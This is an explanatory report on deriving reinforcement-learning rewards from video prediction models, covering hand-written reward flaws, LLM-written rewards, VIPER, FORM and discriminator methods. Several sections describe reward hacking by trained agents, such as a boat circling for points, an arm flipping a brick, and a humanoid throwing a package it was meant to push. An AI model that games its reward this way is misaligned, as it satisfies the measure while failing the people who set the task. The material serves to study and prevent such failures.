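# Learning rewards from video prediction in reinforcement learning

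## What a reward does and what a video model predicts

Learning rewards from video prediction is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule for computing the reward by hand. Since 2023, a line of research has instead taken the reward from a video model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict or generate frames. In its simplest form, the technique gives the agent a high reward when its camera footage looks like a probable continuation of a recording in which the task succeeds.

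### One drawer, two rewards

Suppose a robot arm has to open a closed drawer. At each time step, the agent controlling the arm receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of positions, and picks an action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After the arm and drawer move, the reward function returns a number that grades that step. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start to success or a time limit.

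Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the expected return, a sum over the episode in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting at this rate gives the agent a small incentive to reach the reward sooner.

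*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) includes drawer-opening among its 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. Each observation is a list of 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the handle. Each action is four numbers between −1 and 1. Three move the gripper, and the fourth sets how hard its fingers press. An attempt succeeds if the handle comes within 3 cm of a target point. This test alone gives a sparse reward of 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise.

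The benchmark's own reward is dense, which means that it also grades the steps on the way. It adds two scores of up to 5 points each, one for how near the handle is to its target and one for how near the gripper is to the handle. Each score is full inside a small tolerance and then falls off as 1/(1 + 9a²), where a is the distance beyond the tolerance divided by a fixed margin. For the handle the tolerance is 2 cm and the margin 20 cm. If the handle starts 20 cm from its target, the two rewards compare like this:

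| Moment in the episode | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Arm at its starting position, drawer shut | 0 | about 1.1 |
| Gripper on the handle, drawer shut | 0 | 5.6 |
| Gripper on the handle, 10 cm still to go | 0 | 7.0 |
| Gripper on the handle, drawer open | 1 | 10 |

The sparse reward is hard to argue with and hard to learn from. An arm that moves at random will almost never open a drawer, so nearly every early episode returns zero and the learning algorithm has nothing by which to prefer one episode over another. With the dense reward, any movement towards the handle raises the score. The price is that a person had to choose the terms and their weights, and other people choose differently. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.mobile_manipulation.open_cabinet_drawer* defines a similar chore for another simulated robot, with a maximum of 5. There a gripper resting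 on the handle of a shut drawer earns 1, a fifth of the maximum, where Meta-World pays more than half. (Hand-written rewards go wrong in more serious ways than this.)

The absolute size of a reward also reveals little about how well a policy performs. In Meta-World's pick-and-place task, rewards reached about 1,200 per step in the first set of rewards but only go up to 10 in the current set (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-World+*). Researchers therefore judge a policy by its success rate or by the benchmark's own score, called task reward here, regardless of the reward the agent trained on.

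To compute either drawer reward, a program must know the handle's position to the centimetre. A simulator can look this up, but a robot in a kitchen usually has only a camera, and Yu and colleagues note that object positions are often unavailable outside simulation. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) formulates its problem for an agent that receives only images and does not know the true reward function, and it replaces that function with a model learned from expert demonstrations.

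### What a video model learns

A video is a sequence of frames x₁, x₂, …, x_T. A video model of the predictive kind learns a probability for each next frame given the frames before it. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of the whole video, as a product of these step-by-step probabilities or, in logarithms, as a sum:

log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

In practice the model looks back over a limited window of recent frames and ignores the rest.

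The probability a video model gives to a frame depends on the videos it was trained on. Suppose these are expert videos, which are recordings of the task done well, without action or reward labels. In videos of people and robots opening drawers, a hand that has closed on a handle usually pulls. After a frame with the gripper on the handle, the model therefore gives high probability to a frame in which the drawer is slightly further out, and low probability to one in which the arm drifts away. This difference would be smaller if the same network were trained on miscellaneous household video, where arms often drift away.

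The earlier frames matter too, because a half-open drawer looks the same in a single image whether somebody is opening it or closing it. A score that depends only on the current image cannot distinguish the two. *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) gives this limitation as one reason for using a video model.

Putting a probability on raw pixels is awkward because there are so many of them and most carry little information. Escontrela and colleagues first train a separate network to compress each frame into a small grid of discrete codes, each an entry in a learned dictionary of visual patches. A frame of 64 × 64 pixels becomes an 8 × 8 grid for visually plain scenes and a 16 × 16 grid for busier ones. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, then predicts the codes one after another. The sum of the codes'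 log-probabilities approximates the log-probability of the frame. The exact figure would require a sum over every combination of codes that could have produced the same frame. If the grid is too coarse, small objects vanish from it, and Escontrela and colleagues report losing the ball in the Atari game *Breakout* this way.

Most recent video generators use diffusion instead. Training adds random noise to a clean clip in many small steps. One such step might shrink every value by 1% and add noise with a variance of 0.02; after enough steps only noise remains. The network learns to estimate the noise in a partly noised clip, with the squared error of that estimate as the training loss. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise step by step. A text instruction, a first frame or a robot's actions can steer the process. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei,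 Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of papers up to December 2025, describes diffusion and the closely related flow matching as the dominant design. A code-predicting transformer can compute the probability of a given frame in a single pass, but a diffusion model needs much more computation to do this, so researchers who want a reward from a diffusion model have to look for it elsewhere in the model.

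### Likelihood, entropy and divergence

Three quantities from probability theory recur in this work, and a weighted coin is enough to explain them.

Likelihood is the probability that a model gives to what happened. Its logarithm is 0 for a certain event and grows more negative as the event becomes less probable. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is about −0.7, and that of 0.01 is about −4.6. If a frame has 64 codes, each with a probability of 0.9, its log-likelihood is −6.7. If one of those codes instead has a probability of 0.001, the total drops to −13.5, so a single improbable code can double the penalty for the whole frame. Log-probabilities also suit reinforcement learning because they can be summed over steps, as rewards are. If the reward at each step is the log-probability of the new frame, and γ is 1, then the return for an episode is the log-likelihood of the agent's entire video given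 its first frame.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is before the outcome is known. It is the average negative log-probability of the outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has 0.67, and one that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.06. A video model has low entropy about the next frame when it puts nearly all its probability on one possible frame.

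KL divergence compares two distributions, say the behaviour q that an agent produces and the behaviour p that a video model has learned:

KL(q ‖ p) = (average of −log p over what q produces) − (entropy of q)

The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the agent does things to which the model assigns high probability. The second, the entropy, lowers the divergence when the agent's behavior is more varied. Let p be the coin with 60% heads. An agent that always shows heads has a cross-entropy of 0.51 and an entropy of 0, so its divergence is 0.51. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time has a cross-entropy and entropy both equal to 0.67, so its divergence is 0.

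The agent that always shows heads scores better on likelihood alone (−0.51 per flip against −0.67), although it behaves nothing like the coin. Escontrela and colleagues use the same coin with 1,000 flips. The single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, which practically never occurs, while the sequences that do occur have roughly 600 heads and 400 tails. Maximising likelihood is therefore a different goal from matching a distribution, which requires adding a term for variety to the likelihood. In reinforcement learning, that term is usually an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted situations.

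### Three uses of a video model in control

Roboticists use video models for several purposes, which papers do not always distinguish. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) lists policy learning, planning, simulation, evaluation and data generation, and calls the literature fragmented. Three uses are enough here.

A video model can help choose actions. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) start from a video generator with 14 billion parameters, train it further on manipulation footage, and attach a smaller network that converts its predictions into arm movements. Given an image of the drawer and an instruction to open it, such a system would predict the next eight seconds of video and derive two seconds of motion from that prediction, all in about 0.22 seconds. It succeeded in 58.5% of attempts across ten kinds of task on a real two-armed robot, without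 training on the specific tasks, compared with 40.0% for the better of two rival systems. The video model is part of the policy, so it runs whenever the robot does.

A video model can also simulate the world. Given the agent's action, it predicts the next frames, so the policy can practise on a simulated drawer without wearing out a real one. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes robot world models as learned simulators that provide feedback for evaluating actions, training policies and planning. To predict the effect of each action, such a simulator must be trained on recordings that include the actions.

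This report covers the third use, scoring behaviour. The agent acts in an ordinary environment, real or simulated, and the video model only scores the resulting frames. It does not propose actions or need them as input, and the policy runs without it after training. Mei and colleagues also separate predicting dynamics from predicting rewards in this way. One system in their table, Dreamer 4, does both, so the distinction is more about function than architecture.

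Scoring in this sense differs from an older practice, also called reward prediction, in which a network learns to anticipate rewards that a game already supplies. In *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction*, Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann (2017) trained a network on recordings of five Atari games. From the last four frames and the player's action, it predicted both the next frame and the points about to be scored, reduced to −1, 0 or 1. It did this well. In *Freeway*, the predicted total matched the true one exactly in about 80% of cases after 204 frames; in *Seaquest*, where submarines and divers enter at random, the figure was about 40% after 104 frames. Such predictions help an agent plan in a game that already keeps score. They don't help with a task for which nobody has written a reward, such as one involving a drawer, where a video model's own predictions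 have to provide the reward.

### Why video

Video is appealing as a source partly because there is so much of it. People have filmed themselves doing almost everything one might want a robot to do. The usual alternative is to have an operator record demonstrations by steering a robot through the task, which is expensive.

The other advantage of video is that it needs no action labels. To copy a demonstration directly, a robot needs to know which motor command went with each image, and a film of a person opening a drawer contains no motor commands. Even robot recordings that include actions are hard to combine. Guo and colleagues found that the same leftward movement can be a positive number on one axis in one dataset and a negative number on a different axis in another, so they had to align the coordinate systems before training on the datasets together. A separate network can estimate missing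 actions, but the copied behaviour is then only as good as the estimates. A reward that depends only on frames avoids these problems because the agent learns by trial and error which commands make the drawer move as it does in the recordings.

So far, there is less evidence for the argument from quantity than for the argument from labels. Escontrela and colleagues trained on expert videos from the same environments as their tasks, not on films from the internet. For the Atari and simulated-body tasks, they first trained agents on the benchmark's task reward, then kept the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes as expert videos. For each robot-arm task, a motion planner with full knowledge of the scene produced 100 demonstrations. The videos carried no reward labels, but producing the Atari and simulated-body videos required a reward that somebody had already written. They list this dependence on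 expert footage from the same environment among the limitations of their method, since such footage is not readily available in the real world.

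## Why hand-written rewards are slow to make and often wrong

Rewards like Meta-World's for the drawer are rarely right on the first attempt. A designer writes one, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, adjusts a weight or adds a term, and trains again. This is slow because even a sensible change requires another training run. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% of them had arrived at their most recent reward by this kind of trial and error.

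### Thirty designers and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people write rewards. The participants, who had all studied or used reinforcement learning, were a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at every step it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty.

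The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have defined the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of the participants also rewarded intermediate conditions, such as not being thirsty, a practice known as reward shaping. More than half (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, meaning that for at least one placement of food and water, the policy that earned the most reward was not the one that best kept hunger away.

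For example, one participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The ranking looks reasonable, but an agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and the best policy here is to drink for the whole episode and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step. If it sets out for food nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, it has a 61% chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and then it loses 1 for every step of the walk back to the water. Like this participant, 83% weighed situations one at a time, and only 30% remarked that rewards accumulate.

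Trial and error also fits a reward to the algorithm used in the trials. With one set of four numbers as the reward, agents trained with the DDQN algorithm spent an average of about 232,000 of a million training steps without hunger. Agents trained with A2C, another standard algorithm, averaged 107 steps with the same numbers. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

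The study used one toy task with a one-hour limit, and most participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to professional work. The mistake of judging each situation separately probably does apply, because it doesn't depend on the grid. Professionals have more time but must also choose more than four reward values.

### A wrecked car that outscores a parked one

Published rewards contain errors of the same kind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving. They judged that 13 of the 19 used shaping, for example by penalising lane changes or rewarding overtaking. The eight research teams that described their reward design process to the reviewers had all used trial and error.

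Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks for rewards. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Practically anyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. They applied this check to a reward that came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here d is the distance covered towards the goal in metres, v the speed in km/h, and c the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two quantities, s and o, are the fractions of the car on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Each Δ is the change since the previous step, so over a whole drive the changes add up to the final value minus the initial one. For a 1 km route at 60 km/h, with a crash that destroys the car in the opposite lane, the sums are:

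| Term | Parked | Crash after 500 m | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Collision damage | 0 | −0.00002 | 0 |
| Pavement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite lane | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |

The wreck wins by 501 points. To reverse the order, the penalty for total damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times its actual weight. Nine of the rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail allowed this comparison, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing game, where a crash matters less.)

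An agent that could always arrive would still do so, because arrival pays best. The wrong order matters when arrival is uncertain, and here even the two rewards that passed the check look lax. One of them, for crossing an intersection, paid −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. A successful crossing then earns 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting out the time limit −1. If p is the chance of success, driving and waiting are equally good when

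−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving whenever more than about five crossings in six succeed. On a 20-metre crossing, that works out to a collision every 110 metres or so. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

One reason for such leniency is that, with a realistic collision penalty, an agent that has just started training may learn that never moving is safest. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true weight as the driving improves. This separates what the designer wants from what helps the agent learn, which most of these rewards mixed in a single formula.

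### Circling for points, flipping the brick

When an agent learns to exploit such a flaw, it raises its measured reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The reward was the game's own score, which went up when the agent hit targets along the course but not when it made progress or finished. Because the agent could collect target points any number of times, it learned to circle in a lagoon and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

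Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the boat as a case of bad shaping. They note that extra rewards can change which policy is best unless the rewards are "potential-based". A potential-based reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ could measure progress along the course. With γ = 1, a boat that sails in a circle gains as much on one half of the loop as it loses on the other, so circling earns no net reward. This protection is well known but not widely used. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight discussed such a guarantee.

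The other well-known case involves a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, found that an agent rewarded only for a finished stack never learned the task from the normal starting position. They therefore added rewards for each stage, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for raising it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack, with smoother distance-based terms in between. While they were designing these terms, one version of the grasping reward, as Krakovna and colleagues describe it, depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Because this version did not require the brick to stay upright, the agent earned the reward by turning the brick upside down, without lifting or stacking it.

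Another version of the reward taught the agent to hold on to the brick, because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues had to notice and diagnose several failures before they found a reward that worked. Their final policy stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

Benchmarks in current use have similar flaws. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic examined the hand-written walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. They scripted one policy that hops while facing backwards and another that rocks in place. Both received about as much reward as the best trained policies.

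### Coordinates that a camera does not supply

The Lego rewards, like those for the drawer, depend on object positions, and Popov and colleagues note that finding these positions on a real arm requires extra instruments. The instruments are still needed when the policy is trained on camera images, because the reward is calculated separately and requires the positions.

The agent needs its reward only during training, so engineers can work around this by training it in a simulator, which provides the coordinates, and then moving the finished policy to the robot. This requires a good enough simulation of the robot and its surroundings, which is hard to build for an ordinary kitchen. Popov and colleagues instead started each episode partway through a successful attempt. The sparse reward for a finished stack was then enough, and the agent learned the task in the equivalent of less than an hour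 on 16 simulated robots. But this method requires a person or an earlier policy that can already do the task, and engineers still need a way to check whether the bricks are stacked.

### Language models as reward programmers

A language model could take over the labour of writing rewards, and this is the strongest rival to taking rewards from video. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to automate the trial and error. GPT-4 was given a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, with any existing reward removed, and wrote 16 candidate reward programs. The system trained a policy on each, scored the policies with a measure of task success, and returned the best program to GPT-4 with statistics on how each of its terms had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds and each task had five searches, for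 a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

Across 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat the experts' rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka, combined with a staged training schedule, also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka improved on human-written rewards even when those were poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them, which fits what Booth and colleagues saw in their grid experiment.

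Two requirements limit Eureka's use outside simulation. First, its reward programs take the simulator's state as input. A sample program for rotating an object uses the object's position, rotation and angular velocity, the target rotation, and the fingertip positions. Second, the search requires a success measure to rank the candidate programs, and on 20 of the 29 tasks the benchmark supplied a yes-or-no test for this.

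Work from 2026 has mostly kept the first requirement. *MLREF* (2026), which has a language model revise a reward one module at a time, still takes the environment's code as an input. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies small grid puzzles in which the reward program can read the agent's position and what it is carrying. Rewards that the language model wrote in a single attempt sometimes did harm. On a task that involves avoiding lava, agents succeeded 38% of the time with the generated reward and 64% with no added reward. The common faults were bonuses that piled up without the task getting done, much as in the boat race, and misreadings of the environment's interface. Feeding training results and a diagnosis back to the model raised success on a key-and-door puzzle to 97.6%, from 2.3% with no added reward. However, the diagnosis relied on the success rate,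 and much of the gain came from listing the common faults in the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave single attempts the same list, the feedback showed no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons.

The success measure has proved easier to replace. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to watch the trained policies, score each stage of the task and explain what went wrong, because a success rate can hide bad behaviour. For example, a humanoid trained with a Eureka reward to push a package to a target threw it there instead. The paper's own system produced a policy that pushed the package as instructed, and the system's overall success rates were comparable to Eureka's.

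Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, also used a model that takes video as input, here to find faults in the gaits of simulated robots. A four-legged robot meant to trot may instead pull itself along with its front legs and drag the hind ones, which still earns a high reward for forward motion. Their system scored 86.8% on their measure of trotting, compared with 79.6% for Eureka. They also trained a trotting policy in simulation and deployed it on a real robot. On a creeping gait for another simulated robot, however, their system scored 35.5%, while a method that learns its reward from a language model's preferences scored 54.4%.

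*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers twelve published systems that revise rewards after training. Nine use the benchmark's success score during the search, and the other three rely on judgments by people or models. The researchers also built a system that doesn't use the score. It ranks its candidates by a vision-language model's ratings, and it outperformed all but one of the published score-based systems they tested.

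Judging policies from video also has limits. Two of the researchers watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether the task was done. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (0.78) but poorly on a set of assistive-care tasks (0.36) and on HumanoidBench (0.26). One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Such force is hard to see on video, so a reward from a video model would also have trouble detecting it.

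Language models have therefore removed much of the argument for video rewards for tasks in simulation. Reward code also takes little compute to run. Lee and colleagues trained each tabletop policy for 50 million steps in 2,048 parallel copies of the environment, and they object that large learned reward models take a lot of compute to evaluate at that scale. The case for video rewards is stronger when the code has no coordinates to read, as with a robot that has only a camera and no simulation of its surroundings.

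## Paying the agent for likely video

When a robot has only a camera, the most direct way to get a reward from a video model is to reward the agent for frames that are probable under the model. Escontrela and colleagues did this in 2023 with VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). Many later methods build on VIPER or try to fix its problems.

### From expert videos to a reward

VIPER uses the two networks described earlier, both trained on expert videos. A VQ-GAN compresses each frame into discrete codes, 64 for a simulated body on a plain floor and 256 for an Atari screen or a robot arm at a table. A transformer called VideoGPT predicts the codes in order. For the Atari games and the simulated bodies, one transformer covers each family of tasks and takes a label identifying the task in the video.

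The researchers then freeze both networks and start reinforcement learning. Each step of training runs as follows:

1. The policy receives the current camera frame and picks an action.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns the next frame.
3. The VQ-GAN turns the new frame into codes, and the transformer computes the probability of each code given the recent frames.
4. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, adds an exploration bonus, and records the total as the reward.
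5. The agent stores the frames, action and reward in a buffer of past experience, from which a standard learning algorithm updates the policy.

As a formula, the reward is

r_t = ln p(x_{t+1} | x_{t−k}, …, x_t) + β b_t

where p is the video model, k sets how far back it looks, b_t is the exploration bonus and β is the bonus's weight.

If the robot arm pulls the drawer handle and the drawer slides out as it does in the expert videos, the model might give each of the 256 codes a probability of 0.9, for a likelihood reward of −27.0. If the arm lets go of the handle and drifts away, most of the picture stays the same, but perhaps five codes around the gripper and handle now have a probability of only 0.02, and the reward falls to −46.0. The reward doesn't identify which part of the picture caused the 19-point drop, but through repetition the agent learns that pulling leads to a higher reward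 than letting go.

Because VIPER freezes the video model, a given clip gets the same likelihood reward throughout training, so the rewards in the buffer never go out of date. However, if the policy produces video that is probable but useless, nothing in VIPER lowers the reward for it.

A reward equal to the logarithm of a probability is never positive. This makes no difference in episodes of fixed length, because adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if an episode can end early, an agent that loses points at every step has a reason to end it, even by failing. Rescaling the reward can avoid this, although a reward that is always positive gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

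### An earlier attempt with Mario

The idea predates VIPER by at least five years. In *Internal Model from Observations for Reward Shaping*, Kimura, Tachibana and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the next frame of *Super Mario Bros.* from 15 videos (about 25,000 frames) of people playing the first level. Their agent received a higher reward the closer the actual next frame was to the predicted one.

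This is a simple relative of the likelihood reward. If a network's prediction x̂ is the centre of a Gaussian distribution of fixed width σ, then

ln p(x) = −‖x − x̂‖² / 2σ² + constant

so a smaller error means a higher likelihood. The weakness of a single Gaussian is that it has only one centre. If Mario might either jump or run on, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is a blend of the two frames, which neither real frame matches well. VIPER's transformer can instead give a substantial probability to each of two different sets of codes.

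The plain version of Kimura and colleagues' reward failed because enemies do not appear until Mario moves, so an agent that stood still at the start of the level kept collecting reward. The researchers measured how much reward standing still earned, then rewarded only predictions that scored above that threshold. With this change, the agent learned faster than agents rewarded for the game's score or for curiosity, and it reached a good policy sooner than one rewarded for distance travelled. However, they had to adjust the reward formula for each of their four environments, which they list as a limitation.

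### Why likelihood alone is not enough

Mario received a reward for standing still because it was predictable, even though it is a poor way to play the game. The weighted coin example shows that maximising likelihood has this problem in general, even with a perfect model.

If the expert again behaves like a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a sequence of 1,000 heads has a log-probability of 1,000 × ln 0.6, or about −511 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). A typical sequence, with 600 heads and 400 tails, has a log-probability of about −673 nats. The all-heads sequence is therefore about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular typical sequence. It never turns up in practice because there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ different sequences with exactly 600 heads and only one with 1,000. A likelihood reward doesn't depend on how many such sequences there are, so an agent that maximises it will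 produce heads every time and score about 162 points more than a faithful imitator.

Escontrela and colleagues mention a similar case with images. A model trained on pictures of handwritten digits often assigns its highest likelihood to a blank background, even though none of its training pictures are blank.

To match the expert's whole distribution, the agent has to minimise the KL divergence between q, the distribution of videos that it produces, and p, the one that the video model has learned from the expert. This is an average over the agent's own videos:

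KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(x₁, …, x_T) − ln p(x₁, …, x_T)]

By the chain rule, each logarithm splits into a sum over time steps. The policy has no influence on the first frame, so that frame contributes only a constant. The average of −ln q at each remaining step is the entropy H of the agent's next frame given the frames before it. This leaves

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_t ( E_q[−ln p(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t)] − H_q(x_{t+1} | x₁, …, x_t) ) + constant

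Making this as small as possible means making the sum of ln p and H as large as possible. The first of these is VIPER's likelihood reward, and the second pays the agent for varied behaviour. For the coin, the averages per flip are:

| Agent's share of heads | Likelihood reward | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 80% | −0.59 | 0.50 | −0.09 |
| 60% | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
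| 50% | −0.71 | 0.69 | −0.02 |

The likelihood column is best at 100% heads. With the entropy added, the best agent is the one that matches the coin.

### What the exploration bonus replaces

VIPER uses an exploration bonus instead of calculating this entropy, which would require a model of the agent's own videos. Escontrela and colleagues use two bonuses, Plan2Explore and random network distillation (RND). Plan2Explore trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. RND trains a network to reproduce the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network and rewards the agent for the trained network's error. Both bonuses are large in unfamiliar situations and shrink as the agent gathers experience there.

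The substitute departs from the derivation because its bonus shrinks. An agent that flips the coin soon learns what heads and tails look like, so the bonus for either falls towards zero. Only the likelihood reward remains, and it is highest for heads every time. The entropy term would not fade this way, because it depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is now, however familiar the outcomes have become.

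The weight β is also arbitrary. In the derivation, entropy and log-likelihood have the same units and equal weight. Prediction error and disagreement between networks each have their own scale, so researchers have to find a workable β by experiment, and no value guarantees that the best policy reproduces the expert's distribution.

For many tasks this loss may not matter much. A robot that opens a drawer the same way every time still completes the task. The bonus also helps early in training by keeping the agent from settling on the first moderately probable behaviour it finds. The loss is serious when the most probable video does not show the task being done, as with the blank digit or the motionless Mario, because then only the bonus, which fades, draws the agent away from that video.

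### Subtracting a model of the agent

It is possible to keep the entropy term by learning the second model. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, start from the same KL divergence and train one model on the expert's observations and another on the agent's. The reward is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

r_t = ln p_expert(x_t | x_{t−1}) − ln p_agent(x_t | x_{t−1})

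The researchers train the expert's model in advance and freeze it, as in VIPER, but they keep updating the agent's model as the policy changes. Suppose the agent shows 80% heads, and its model assigns heads a probability of 0.8. Each head earns ln 0.6 − ln 0.8 = −0.29, and each tail earns ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = +0.69. The reward pushes the agent to show more tails until it reaches the expert's rate of 60% heads, where both outcomes earn zero.

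Jaegle and colleagues tested the method, which they call FORM, on 13 tasks with simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite. For each task they recorded 1,000 episodes from an expert trained on the task reward. FORM nearly equalled the expert on many tasks, scoring 978 against the expert's 983 for walking on two legs and 783 against 810 for walking with a full humanoid. It fell further behind on some others, such as running with a two-legged "cheetah", where it scored 828 against 931.

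The observations in these experiments were lists of 6 to 78 numbers describing the body's position and motion, rather than video, and the models that predict them are small. Jaegle and colleagues expected images to require larger models and bring added difficulties. With a video transformer, the second model would have to keep learning throughout training, which would take considerable computation. VIPER avoids this by using a bonus instead. Jaegle and colleagues also found that an expert model's likelihood on its training data was a poor guide to how well an agent would learn from it, so they could only find out by training the agent.

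### Training a discriminator instead

Before VIPER, researchers who wanted to imitate an expert without action labels mostly used adversarial methods. These methods train a network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and reward the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator and the agent train against each other, so the reward changes as the agent improves.

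Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, used this approach to make animated characters move naturally. Their discriminator looks at a pair of successive poses and outputs a score D. Its training pulls the score towards 1 for pairs from recorded motion and towards −1 for pairs from the agent. The reward is

r = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0, and 0 when D is −1 or lower. In most of their experiments this reward controlled only the style of movement. A separate hand-written reward, with equal weight, specified the task.

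Adversarial training can fail if the discriminator learns an easy way to recognise the agent, because every behaviour then gets a reward near zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. The agent may also settle on a narrow range of behaviour that the discriminator classifies as real, which is known as mode collapse. Peng and colleagues note that training can also become unstable when the discriminator's score slopes steeply around the real data, because the policy then overshoots the behaviour it should settle on. They added a penalty on such slopes and found it crucial for stable training.

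In the comparison by Jaegle and colleagues, a plain discriminator scored 1.2 on humanoid walking, where the expert scored 810. Adding a tuned slope penalty raised its score to 798, slightly above that of FORM, the likelihood method. The penalized discriminator also beat FORM on the cheetah, 921 to 828. So with clean data, a well-tuned discriminator imitated about as well as FORM.

FORM had a clearer advantage when the observations contained irrelevant details. The researchers added either 8 or 16 meaningless binary digits to every observation and held them constant within an episode. The expert's recordings used only a limited set of digit patterns, while the agent could encounter any pattern. With 8 digits and only ten patterns in the recordings, FORM maintained its performance, but the discriminator with the slope penalty did much worse. A discriminator that sees two successive observations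 estimates the logarithm of a ratio with two parts:

ln [p_expert(x_t | x_{t−1}) / p_agent(x_t | x_{t−1})] + ln [p_expert(x_{t−1}) / p_agent(x_{t−1})]

The first part compares what the expert and the agent do next in the same situation, and FORM uses only this part. The second compares how often they get into that situation. If an observation contains a pattern the expert never encountered, the second part becomes extremely negative, however well the agent moves. A room with different wallpaper could have the same effect on a robot. However, FORM's expert model also had to make predictions from unfamiliar patterns, which limited FORM's advantage. With 16 digits, FORM did poorly on a task that requires the humanoid to stand.

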